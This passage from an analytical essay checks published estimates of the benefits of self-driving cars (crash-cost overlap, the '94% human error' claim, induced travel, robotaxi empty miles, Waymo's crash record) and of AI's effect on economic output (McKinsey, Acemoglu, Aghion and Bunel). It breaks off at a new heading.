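The most serious overlap is in the crash term, which is the largest at either end. Montgomery took his figures from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010 (Revised)*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. They put the harm from crashes in 2010 at $242 billion in money costs and $836 billion with lives and suffering. Montgomery assumed that self-driving cars would eliminate all crashes involving distraction, alcohol or speeding, and no others:

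| Factor | Share of money costs | Share of full costs |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| Alcohol | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| Speeding | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Sum | 56% | 62% |

Applying these sums to the two totals gives $135 billion and $520 billion, or $118 billion and $503 billion after he moves the delays.

But one crash can involve all three factors. A drunk driver who is speeding while looking at a phone appears in all three rows, and Montgomery prevents that crash three times. If the factors were independent, the share of costs involving at least one of them would follow from the formula for overlapping savings:

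1 − (0.852 × 0.768 × 0.757) = 50.5%

The corrected figure is $422 billion a year instead of $520 billion, about $98 billion less. The same correction to the money costs gives 46%, or $111 billion, which is $23 billion less.

The factors also overlap. Blincoe and colleagues point to a "significant overlap" between alcohol and speeding, and state that the two estimates "should not be added together". They give the same warning about many of their other categories. The warning is easy to miss because it appears at the end of their chapter on speeding, 150 pages after the summary table that lists the shares one above another. If every crash caused by alcohol also involved speeding, the combined share would fall to about 36%, or $297 billion. The true figure is presumably between $297 billion and $422 billion.

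Montgomery avoided a related mistake by counting only the crashes that alcohol caused, which account for 23.2% of the full costs, instead of all crashes in which alcohol was present, which account for 28.2%. No such figure exists for speeding. Blincoe and colleagues count every crash in which a driver was going too fast and say it is uncertain how many of those crashes the speed caused.

Police often fail to record distraction, which causes an error in the other direction. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) corrected for this in their update, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, and raised distraction's share of the full costs to 29%. Alcohol's share was 21% and speeding's was 16%, and the total had grown to $1.37 trillion. The three shares now add to 66%, while the formula gives 53%. Adding them would overstate the avoidable harm by about $180 billion,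 a larger error than in 2018, though the corrected total would also be larger.

The full cost also depends on the value that analysts put on a life. Blincoe and colleagues used $8.86 million for 2010, which gives a total harm of $836 billion. The range of values that the Department of Transportation considers reasonable gives totals from $546 billion to $1.12 trillion, and half of that is $273 billion to $560 billion. This uncertainty is larger than the overlap.

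Montgomery also applied a strict baseline to one cause of death but not to the others. He left out the harm from unworn seat belts because an ordinary car could also refuse to move until everyone had buckled up. But he included alcohol and speeding, even though an ordinary car could also test its driver's breath or limit its own speed. Lawmakers could require any of these features without waiting for self-driving cars. Drivers have resisted all of them, so including alcohol and speeding is defensible, but treating seat belts differently is inconsistent.

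A stronger reason for doubt, from his own discussion, is that people who drink and drive or enjoy speeding are probably among the least willing to buy a self-driving car. Until everyone has one, the buyers will tend to be people who cause less harm than average.

### What the car costs

Montgomery's free time figures are gross, meaning they don't subtract what buyers pay for the technology. He calculates that if it added $10,000 to the price of a car, 3.8 million people a year would buy it and their consumer surplus would be $34 billion, compared with the gross figure of $98.5 billion. The $64.5 billion difference is partly what those buyers pay for the technology and partly the benefit lost because everyone else decides not to buy it.

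At that price only about a fifth of new cars would drive themselves, yet Montgomery calculates the congestion and crash benefits as if all of them did. Even at no extra cost, only 9.7 million of the 17.5 million yearly buyers in the survey would choose one, and some of the others wanted a discount. Full adoption would therefore require a government to pay or compel the reluctant buyers, and the total should subtract whatever they lose. Montgomery acknowledges that full adoption would take considerably stronger incentives, but he subtracts neither the price nor the reluctant buyers' losses.

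The price is simple to add. If every new car costs $3,000 more, as Fagnant and Kockelman assume for a mature market, 17.5 million cars cost an extra $53 billion a year. The table applies this and the corrections above, in billions of dollars:

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery's total | 275 | 796 |
| Count each crash once, if causes are independent | −23 | −98 |
| Correct the arithmetic on oil | −4 | −15 |
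| Cut free time by 15% instead of 30% | +15 | +33 |
| Corrected gross benefit | 263 | 716 |
| Extra price of $3,000 a car | −53 | −53 |
| Benefit after the price of the cars | 210 | 663 |

At $10,000 a car, the figures in the last line would be $88 billion and $541 billion. Shared cars could lower the total cost if people bought fewer cars. The table also omits some benefits that Montgomery described but left out of his total, such as travel for the roughly 20 million Americans whose health makes it hard, and a wider choice of jobs within a tolerable commute.

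The corrections lower his gross benefit by only 4% at the low end and 10% at the high end, partly because one of them raises it. The result depends much more on how many crashes the cars would prevent.

### How "94% of crashes" became a forecast

Advocates often claim that human error causes 94% of crashes and that self-driving cars will therefore prevent that share. The number comes from an NHTSA survey published in 2008, in which investigators studied a national sample of crashes and assigned each one a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to it. They assigned it to the driver in an estimated 2,046,000 crashes, or 94%.

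*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) points out that NHTSA said assigning the critical reason to the driver was not "intended to blame the driver for causing the crash". Drivers' critical reasons include drunkenness and distraction, but also wrong guesses about what another driver was about to do. The critical reason is the last failure before a crash, not necessarily the only one. If a driver brakes too late for a queue hidden behind a badly designed bend, the critical reason may be assigned to the driver, although a better road would also have prevented the crash.

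The wording has since become stronger, including in the government's own publications. The 2015 report on crash costs, citing the same survey, calls driver factors the primary cause of 95.4% of crashes, and the 2023 report calls them "a principal cause" of 94%. According to *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, self-driving car companies went further and claimed they could eventually eliminate all of those crashes.

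Fagnant and Kockelman's careful calculation includes the same step. They note that human error is the main reason for over 90% of crashes. They then assume that self-driving cars will be 50% safer than other cars when they make up 10% of the fleet, and 90% safer when they make up 90%, justifying the higher figure by "the near-elimination of human errors". At 90% adoption, that figure yields 4.2 million fewer crashes and 21,700 fewer deaths a year, along with most of the dollar total. They assume only half the improvement for pedestrians and cyclists, and a quarter for motorcyclists.

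Engineers also use the 94% figure to set targets. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which works out how precisely a car must know its position, cites the figure and adopts the goal of making roads a hundred times safer. Its target is two fatal crashes for every 10 billion miles, a rate taken from recent commercial aviation. A demanding target is sensible for designing a part. As a forecast, it would exceed even what the 94% implies, because preventing every crash assigned to drivers would still leave 6% of crashes and make roads about 17 times safer.

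Going from "drivers made the last error in 94% of crashes" to "self-driving cars will prevent 94%" requires two more assumptions. The car must avoid every error that the human made, and it must make no new errors. In symbols:

Share of crashes prevented = 94% × (share of those errors the car avoids) − new crashes the car causes

The 94% forecast sets the share of errors avoided to 100% and the number of new crashes to zero, two extreme values that don't follow from the survey. But the formula leaves out one possible gain, since a car that brakes sooner might avoid some of the other 6% of crashes. Fagnant and Kockelman note that human errors often contribute even when investigators assign the critical reason to the vehicle or the road.

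*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* attributes about 50% of crashes to overt human error, such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules. Montgomery's three factors give a similar figure, 50.5%, after correcting for overlap, although his is a share of costs rather than crashes.

### The insurers' estimate of one third

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, tested the assumption using the same NHTSA survey. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how its researchers went through the files of more than 5,000 crashes that the police had reported. In each crash, an ambulance crew had come to the scene and at least one vehicle had needed towing. The researchers sorted what the drivers did wrong into five types:

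- Sensing and perceiving: the driver was distracted, could not see properly or noticed a hazard too late.
- Predicting: the driver misjudged a gap, another vehicle's speed or what someone else would do.
- Planning and deciding: the driver went too fast for the conditions, drove aggressively or followed too closely.
- Execution and performance: the driver swerved wrongly, overcorrected or otherwise lost control.
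- Incapacitation: the driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never failed, but took the same risks that people take. Such cars would prevent crashes caused only by perception errors (23% of the total) and crashes with an incapacitated driver (10%). The other two-thirds might still happen.

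One of the researchers' assumptions makes the 33% too low. They counted a perception error as avoidable only when no other type of error contributed to the crash. A speeding driver who was looking at a phone might have stopped in time if he had been watching the road, so better perception would have prevented some of the crashes in the other two-thirds. The assumption of perfect sensors has the opposite effect. IIHS gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software was slow to identify her, did not predict that she would cross in front of it and failed to take the right evasive action.

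If the cars prevented a third of crash costs, the gain would be about $279 billion, compared with the $422 billion left after correcting Montgomery's overlap. Fagnant and Kockelman's $355 billion would fall to about $130 billion if the cars were a third safer instead of 90% safer. The $279 billion and $130 billion estimates are probably somewhat low, because the 33% is a share of crashes rather than of costs, and drunk driving causes an unusually large share of the worst crashes. Drunk driving accounts for 11% of the cost of crashes that only damage vehicles but 40% of the money cost of deaths.

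Supporters can reply that self-driving cars need not take the same risks as people. A car programmed to always obey the speed limit, keep its distance and slow down near pedestrians will avoid many crashes that perfect eyesight would not. IIHS agrees, and its main recommendation is that designers put safety ahead of passengers' preferences. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes in its sample. If careful programming prevented all of those, and none overlapped with the first 33%, the cars could prevent up to 73% of crashes, more than twice the headline figure. Companies that run driverless taxis have since gathered crash records, which are better evidence than any classification of human mistakes.

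Cautious driving takes more time, however, which affects the other benefits in the tallies. Montgomery's estimate for congestion relies on cars following one another more closely. He calculates that cutting the gap between cars at 60 miles an hour from two seconds to half a second would roughly triple the number a lane can carry. Cautious drivers normally leave more room, but cars could be both cautious and close together if they were linked by radio, so that a whole line of them could brake together. A large gain in capacity would require a large share of linked cars. Fagnant and Kockelman cite estimates that such cars would raise a lane's capacity by about 1% if they made up a tenth of traffic, 21% at half and 80% at nine-tenths.

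In the early years, a careful self-driving car will mostly share the road with human drivers, leaving wider gaps and keeping to speed limits that others ignore. Fagnant and Kockelman expected congestion savings to provide two-thirds of the money benefits at 10% adoption, which is when those savings are hardest to reconcile with such caution. An extra five minutes matters less to an owner who can read than to one who has to drive, but the people driving behind are delayed without gaining any free time.

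## Self-driving cars: extra travel, slow adoption and the robotaxi record

When travel gets cheaper or easier, people do more of it. A self-driving car lets its owner read or sleep on the way, and it can also drive with nobody inside, to fetch a relative or find a parking space. Planners call the additional driving induced travel. In a benefit tally it is an offset, because fuel use, crashes and congestion depend on how many miles people drive as well as on the harm done in each mile:

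Harm that remains = (1 − cut in harm per mile) × (1 + growth in miles)

If cars burn 20% less fuel per mile and people drive 25% more, fuel use stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. This kind of calculation can understate congestion, because delays grow faster than traffic on a nearly full road.

### Fixed miles and longer commutes

Montgomery's total for SAFE, $275 billion to $796 billion a year, assumes that Americans won't drive more miles, yet he also presents longer commutes as a benefit. He calculates that a worker who now tolerates a 4.9-mile drive to work would tolerate 10 miles in a self-driving car, which would quadruple the area in which she could look for a job. He avoided double counting by leaving this gain out of the total, but the two claims cannot both come true in full. Commuters who travel twice as far use up the time they saved from shorter jams and add to traffic. The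 10-mile figure also assumes that congestion disappears, while his congestion estimate assumes that only 59% of it does.

Montgomery defends the assumption that miles driven stay fixed partly by arguing that travel responds weakly to cost, with a 10% cut in the cost per mile adding less than 4% to the miles driven. But self-driving cars would cut the cost of commuting by much more than 10%. His figures imply that a mile of congested commuting costs about 96 cents, with 40 cents for running the car and 56 cents for the driver's time. In a self-driving car on the same road, the time would cost about 20 cents and the whole mile about 60 cents, or 38% less. By his rule, commuting would rise by up to 15%, or up to 19% if the congestion also disappeared. Commutes would double only if people spent the entire saving on distance.

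A 19% increase is still well below the 50% rise in road capacity that Montgomery expects, so this argument works once every car drives itself, provided no car travels empty. It works less well during the changeover, because on the slower of SAFE's two adoption paths Montgomery counts no congestion savings until three-quarters of the fleet is self-driving, while owners can start travelling more the day they buy their cars.

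He also argues that extra traffic limits itself, because if the jams came back, trips would take longer and people would travel less. That is true of trips people add because the roads are faster. It is much less true of trips they add because they can work on the way, since they lose less time in a jam than they used to, or of trips by empty cars, which have nobody inside to delay. Traffic could therefore end up worse than today's.

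Finally, he argues that people only make extra trips that are worth the expense to them, so the extra trips are on balance good. He is right that a tally of welfare should count their value, though he leaves it out himself by assuming that miles driven stay fixed. But travellers don't bear all the harm their trips do. Suppose an owner sends her car five miles home and back again to avoid a $15 parking charge. The ten extra miles cost her $4, so she gains $11. If the car delays other people by more than about 80 minutes in total, they lose more than she gains, at Montgomery's value of commuting time. Part of the $15 may also be a transfer from the owner of the car park, not a gain to society.

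### Households with a chauffeur

Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur to see how people would behave if they owned a self-driving car. The chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars for 60 hours a week and could run errands alone. Thirty-four households had the service for one week and nine for two, and they still paid for fuel and parking. The researchers tracked phones and cars during the chauffeur weeks and the weeks before and after.

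Households drove 60% more miles when they had a chauffeur. Excluding trips with only the chauffeur in the car, most of them to collect someone or take the car home, the increase was 33%. Transit trips fell by about 70%, while walking fell only slightly. Retired people drove 121% more, and families with children only 18% more. One participant with a disability, who had relied on transit for everything, cut a one-hour commute in half and travelled twice as far for social visits. A total that counts all the extra miles as a drawback would leave out benefits like these.

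The size of the increase is uncertain. Only 43 of the 862 invited households took part, 88% of the participants had a degree, and two-thirds said they could not wait for self-driving cars. People are also likely to make unusual trips when they have a free chauffeur for a week. When the researchers excluded trips that started or ended outside the region, the increase fell to 44%. Six of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks drove less in the second. Other weaknesses probably made the figure too low. Some people avoided late trips to spare the chauffeur, and 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more. The experiment could not show what happens when everyone drives more, because 43 households are too few to congest Sacramento's roads.

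Even half the measured increase would matter. The estimates behind Montgomery's rule come from cars that can't move without a driver, so they miss the empty trips. The table applies the formula to the full 60%:

| Cut in harm per mile | Change in total harm with 60% more miles | Growth in miles that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% more | 25% |
| 33% | 7% more | 50% |
| 50% | 20% less | 100% |
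| 80% | 68% less | 400% |

After correcting for overlap, Montgomery's three crash causes account for about half of crash costs. If people drove 60% more and crash costs rose in proportion to miles, the $422 billion saving would shrink to about $174 billion.

In *Help or Hindrance?*, Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) built some scenarios in which automation nearly halved the energy used by road transport and others in which automation nearly doubled it. They found that partial automation could deliver many of the savings, while the main risk of an increase came with full automation.

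Kara Kockelman, who co-wrote the 2015 tally that included congestion savings, said in 2017 that she expected self-driving cars to improve safety but worsen congestion. Mobility Lab's *Fully autonomous vehicles may make us safer, but could add to traffic* (2017) lists her reasons, including longer trips, new travellers without licences, and people and freight moving from planes and trains to the road. The same article puts the national gain at $1.4 trillion a year without subtracting anything for the extra congestion. The two gains it adds to get that total match Morgan Stanley's figures for crashes and productivity, which sum to only $1.13 trillion.

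### Robotaxis with nobody aboard

California requires driverless taxi operators to report their mileage monthly, so the share of miles they drive empty can be calculated. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the filings of Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs the largest American service. Its cars drove 86.3 million miles in the state from August 2023 to December 2025, with a passenger aboard for 53.6% of them. That share began at 36% and has been between 55% and 57% since mid-2025, which leaves 43% to 45% of the miles empty. The average empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, 56.7% of the miles in California were empty in June 2026, according to figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut.

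Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. A robotaxi therefore adds little traffic if it replaces an Uber, but a lot if it replaces a private car. On SAFE's faster path, shared cars eventually cover about two-thirds of all miles. If 43% of their driving were empty, they would have to drive 118 miles to replace every 67 miles of today's travel. Total traffic would rise by about 50% even if nobody made an extra journey, which would use up the entire increase in road capacity that Montgomery expects.

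Larger fleets might reduce the share of driving done without passengers, and much of that driving may happen when roads are quiet. It would also help if strangers shared rides, but Waymo's trips carry 1.4 people on average, and that number has barely changed. Montgomery wrote that shared cars might spend up to half their time cruising between passengers, yet he kept total miles fixed.

### The adoption timetable

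SAFE gave Montgomery two adoption paths. On the slower one, shared self-driving cars arrive in 2022 and private ones in 2030. Every new car sold in the country from then on is self-driving, so the whole fleet would be self-driving by 2050. Self-driving cars cover 12.5% of all miles in 2030 on the slower path and 20% on the faster one.

The starting date was nearly right, since Waymo opened its full-time commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, but the scale is far behind. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In the spring it was covering a little over 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire, or about 200 million a year. That is 0.007% of the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. To reach 12.5% by 2030, self-driving cars would have to cover about 1,800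 times as many miles a year.

Waymo's mileage in California grew by an average of 15% a month up to the end of 2025, a pace that would reach the target in about four and a half years, but growth has slowed sharply. Waymo's published national total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026), and it rose by roughly 50 million in each of the next two quarters. Competitors are expanding too. Zoox has opened to the public in Las Vegas (*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, 2026), and Tesla has run a trial in Austin in which remote staff could step in (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). These are all taxi fleets, whereas SAFE's slower path depends mainly on private buyers.

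Montgomery used the two paths to estimate that the benefits up to 2050 have a present value of $3.2 trillion to $6.3 trillion, discounted at 3%. The lower figure looks too high for the slower path. Benefits that rose in a straight line from zero in 2022 to $275 billion in 2050 would be worth about $2.1 trillion, and he describes them as reaching half their final level only in 2043, later than they would on a straight line. If the same straight-line rise began ten years later, the value up to 2050 would be about $0.8 trillion, more than 60% lower, though much of the difference would be benefits that arrive after 2050.

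### Waymo's crash record

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government but not the cars' mileage. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage, so the good evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its miles. We can learn little from Waymo's record about other companies' cars.

In the newest peer-reviewed comparison, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, matched its cars with human drivers by time of day and day of the week as well as place. In 127 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*. More than half of the difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human drivers crash at two to six times their average rate in the hours after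 midnight, and Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as they do.

The newest peer-reviewed figures by type of crash come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The table shows the reductions it found, as quoted by Human Progress, beside Waymo's count to June 2026. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

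| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers, 271.3 million miles | Waymo, same miles | Reduction | Reduction at 56.7 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 82% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 93% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 74% |
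| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | – |

Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). The totals include crashes that were someone else's fault. IIHS researchers found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. These reductions are far larger than the one-third that IIHS estimated in 2020 for cars whose only advantages were seeing well and never being drunk.

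Driverless cars have fewer injuries partly because they often carry no one. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars' crashes happened with nobody aboard. In the crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. With a passenger aboard, the driverless share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

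Empty driving also reduces the safety benefit per journey. If 43% of the miles are empty, a Waymo drives about 1.75 miles for each mile with a passenger. Its injury crashes per passenger mile are then about 32% of a private driver's, a reduction of 68% instead of 82%. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus trip adds a small number of crashes. Waymo writes that, because its cars have over 80% fewer crashes, its service could cause a net increase only if total driving grew by more than 80%. The correct threshold is at least 400%, as the last row of the earlier table shows, so Waymo's error understates its own case.

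The record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets in these five areas. Waymo does not yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison, none of the five areas gets much snow, and deaths are too rare for a separate result. Multiplying Waymo's crash reduction by the nation's mileage gives an implausible total. Its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, which over 3.2 trillion miles would come to 9.9 million a year. Police recorded only 10.5 million vehicles in crashes of every kind in 2022, and most of those crashes injured nobody. The total is so high partly because Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and partly because its cars drive where crashes are common. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

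### Ordinary cars are getting safer too

Comparing Waymo with today's drivers shows what its cars have achieved so far. A forecast for 2050 needs a different baseline, because by then nearly all the cars people still drive themselves will be newer than today's and have better brakes and sensors.

Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, measured part of this difference by counting insurance claims for damage and injury to other people over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

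Comparing Waymo's cars with drivers of newer cars instead of average drivers barely changes the percentage reduction in injury claims, but it lowers the number of claims avoided. Suppose average drivers cause 100 injury claims over some distance. Waymo's cars cause 8, and the results imply that drivers of newer cars cause 80. Replacing average drivers avoids 92 claims, while replacing drivers of newer cars avoids 72, or 22% fewer. Some of that gap may reflect who buys new cars rather than what the cars can do.

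Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Fitting it to all other cars would reduce Waymo's advantage, but those cars would also hit Waymo's less often, which would offset part of the reduction. Jang found about eight serious crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind for every one in which the driverless car did the hitting. If automatic braking in all other cars halved both the 169 expected rear-end injury crashes and Waymo's 88, Waymo would avoid about 800 injury crashes instead of 841.

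## AI and economic output: from lists of uses to trillions of dollars

In June 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would make the American economy about 0.7% more productive over ten years, worth roughly $200 billion a year. A 0.7% gain for the whole world would be about $0.8 trillion a year, less than a third of McKinsey's low estimate. Most of the gap comes from how the two totals were calculated.

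### Sixty-three uses, priced one by one

McKinsey's consultants listed 63 uses of generative AI in 16 business functions and estimated what each function would save as a share of its costs. The estimates were 30–45% for customer service, 20–45% for software engineering, 10–15% for research and development and 5–15% for marketing. Measuring savings against spending excludes transfers, such as the customers a shop wins from a rival by advertising better.

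Four areas supplied about three-quarters of the total, as Gordon and Murray (2023) reported in Fortune. The headline, *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*, included only the top of the range.

The consultants then added an estimate of the time workers would save on everything else they do. Some of that time was already counted in the 63 uses, because AI lowers the cost of customer service, for example, mainly by saving workers' time. They subtracted the overlap, which many tallies fail to do, and arrived at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year. The extra time savings add $3.5 trillion to both the low and high estimates, so the whole width of the range comes from the 63 uses.

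McKinsey's headline range, in trillions of dollars, is not tied to a date or an adoption rate. The company handled adoption in a separate calculation, which got far less attention. There it estimated that generative AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt it and whether workers put the saved time to good use. Over 17 years, that adds up to between 1.7% and nearly 11%. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the low estimate gives about $1.7 trillion a year by 2040, below the bottom of the headline range.

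Later surveys of forecasts sometimes fail to separate generative AI from other automation. Haskel and Corrado report that published estimates for AI range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, and credit the top figure to McKinsey's 2023 work. That figure closely matches McKinsey's upper estimate for generative AI combined with all other automation.

### McKinsey's earlier total for connected devices

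In 2015, McKinsey estimated that the "internet of things", meaning connected devices such as factory sensors, smart meters and health trackers, could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2021, it put the value in 2020 at $1.6 trillion and cut the range for 2025 to $2.8–6.3 trillion. Its range for 2030 was $5.5–12.6 trillion, with a top figure slightly higher than the one it had first given for 2025.

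In the 2015 report, about 40% of the value depended on the same condition, that devices from different makers work together. In 2021 the consultants listed this requirement as one of the obstacles, along with the difficulty of changing how organisations work, installation costs, and worries about security and privacy.

The midpoint of the 2025 range fell by about 39%. Applying the UK government's rule for optimism bias would cut the forecaster's next total by a similar share. One revised forecast is weak evidence for such a cut, though, and the $1.6 trillion is McKinsey's own estimate rather than an independent measurement. AI also spreads more easily than sensors, since an office worker can start using a chatbot without anyone installing hardware.

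### Other headline totals

The accounting firm PwC forecast in 2017 that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, an increase of 14%. It expected $6.6 trillion to come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more and better products. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs forecast a gain of 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year, according to the economist Tom Cunningham's list of predictions, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Goldman's economists also expected American labour productivity to grow just under 1.5 percentage points a year faster for a decade once most firms had adopted AI.

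PwC's newer forecast is that AI could raise global GDP by up to 15% by 2035. Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035 says PwC* (2025) reports that the gain could shrink to 8% if trust and cooperation are weaker, and to 1% in a pessimistic case. It also puts the best case at one extra percentage point of growth a year, which adds up to only about 10% over ten years. Reaching 15% by 2035 would take about 1.4 points a year.

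Two recent totals are larger mainly because of how they were calculated. In June 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) forecast $22.5 trillion of value from AI by 2031, summed over seven years, and gave a growth rate of 35.6% a year. If that rate applies to the yearly value, it would rise from about $1.1 trillion in 2025 to $6.7 trillion in 2031. IDC's 2024 forecast also counted "indirect and induced" effects, which IDC said would bring $4.60 into the economy for each dollar that businesses spent on AI. The British and American governments tell their analysts to leave out these multiplier effects.

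ITWeb, a South African news site, reported research that AI could add up to $6.6 trillion, or 15%, to the American economy by 2034. It then applied the 15% to today's world economy of $111 trillion to get more than $16 trillion. But $6.6 trillion is 15% of $44 trillion, which is far more than American output today, so ITWeb applied a share of a future economy to the present one. The calculation also assumes that every country gains as much, proportionally, as the United States. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) project gains in the other G7 countries up to 50% smaller than in the United States.

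### Hulten's theorem

Economists who distrust lists of uses mostly start from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, when one activity becomes more productive, the whole economy's total factor productivity rises by

Gain for the economy = gain in the activity × the activity's size relative to GDP

Suppose parcel delivery is 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce 0.2% more with the same labour and capital. The theorem holds because, in a competitive market, the workers and vans no longer needed for parcels can produce other things worth about as much as the delivery firms save.

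This rules out the kind of double counting that may have affected the sector estimates for the internet, because a shop that pays less for delivery has not become more productive. The theorem also implies that even a very large improvement in a small activity makes only a small difference to the economy. But it is exact only for small changes, and it assumes that markets work well.

To apply it to AI, Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

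- Tasks that AI could speed up: 19.9% of the economy, from a 2023 study of what language models could do.
- Share of those tasks where using AI would pay: 23%, from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
- Labour cost saved on each such task: 27%, the average of a trial of professional writing (40%) and a study of customer service staff (14%).
- Labour's share of the cost of those tasks: 57%.

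The first two give the share of the economy that AI affects, 4.6%. The last two give the average cost saving in that share, 15.4%. The product is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. He then argued that AI would save less on hard tasks, where success depends on context and nobody can easily check the answer, and lowered the total to a little over 0.5%.

### The same formula with different inputs

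Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, ran Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his estimate. Both papers use the same equation, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, so the whole difference comes from the inputs. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time.

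| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's four numbers | 0.7% |
| AI could speed up 60% of tasks instead of 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Using AI pays in 50% of those tasks instead of 23% | 1.5% |
| AI saves 40% of labour cost instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| The second and third changes together | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 6.8% |

The first change matters most and is the hardest to defend. The 60% comes from a study that rated whole occupations by the abilities they need. AI may be useful in accounting, but an accountant may still spend much of the week on tasks it doesn't speed up. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not measure shares of GDP, but they expect the share to be similar.

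Aghion and Bunel have a much stronger case on profitability. The 23% is the share that American firms would have found worthwhile at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. The computer vision study itself found that the share would rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fell by around 20% a year, and to about 80% if they halved every year. Aghion and Bunel chose the 20% rate because it matched the recent fall in the price of computing.

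The 40% saving includes a trial in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that trial out because, Aghion and Bunel report, the task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also used the customer service result after several months, about 25%, where he had used the first month's 14%. The later figure is better for a ten-year forecast. Combining their view of costs and savings with Acemoglu's 19.9% gives 2.3%, which is three times his total and a third of theirs.

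They also tried a method that doesn't use a list of tasks. American labour productivity growth was 0.8 percentage points higher during the computer boom of 1996–2007 than in the years before, and European growth was 1.3 points higher in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electric motors. If AI matches those speed-ups, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual growth. This method assumes that the technology caused the whole speed-up, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war.

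The two results are closer than they look, because one measures total factor productivity and the other measures labour productivity. Labour productivity rises more because firms also buy extra equipment. With a labour share of 57%, a gain of 0.68 points in total factor productivity corresponds to about 1.2 points in labour productivity. People often quote forecasts without naming the measure, and confusing the two changes a figure by two-thirds or more.

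### An estimate from Claude conversations

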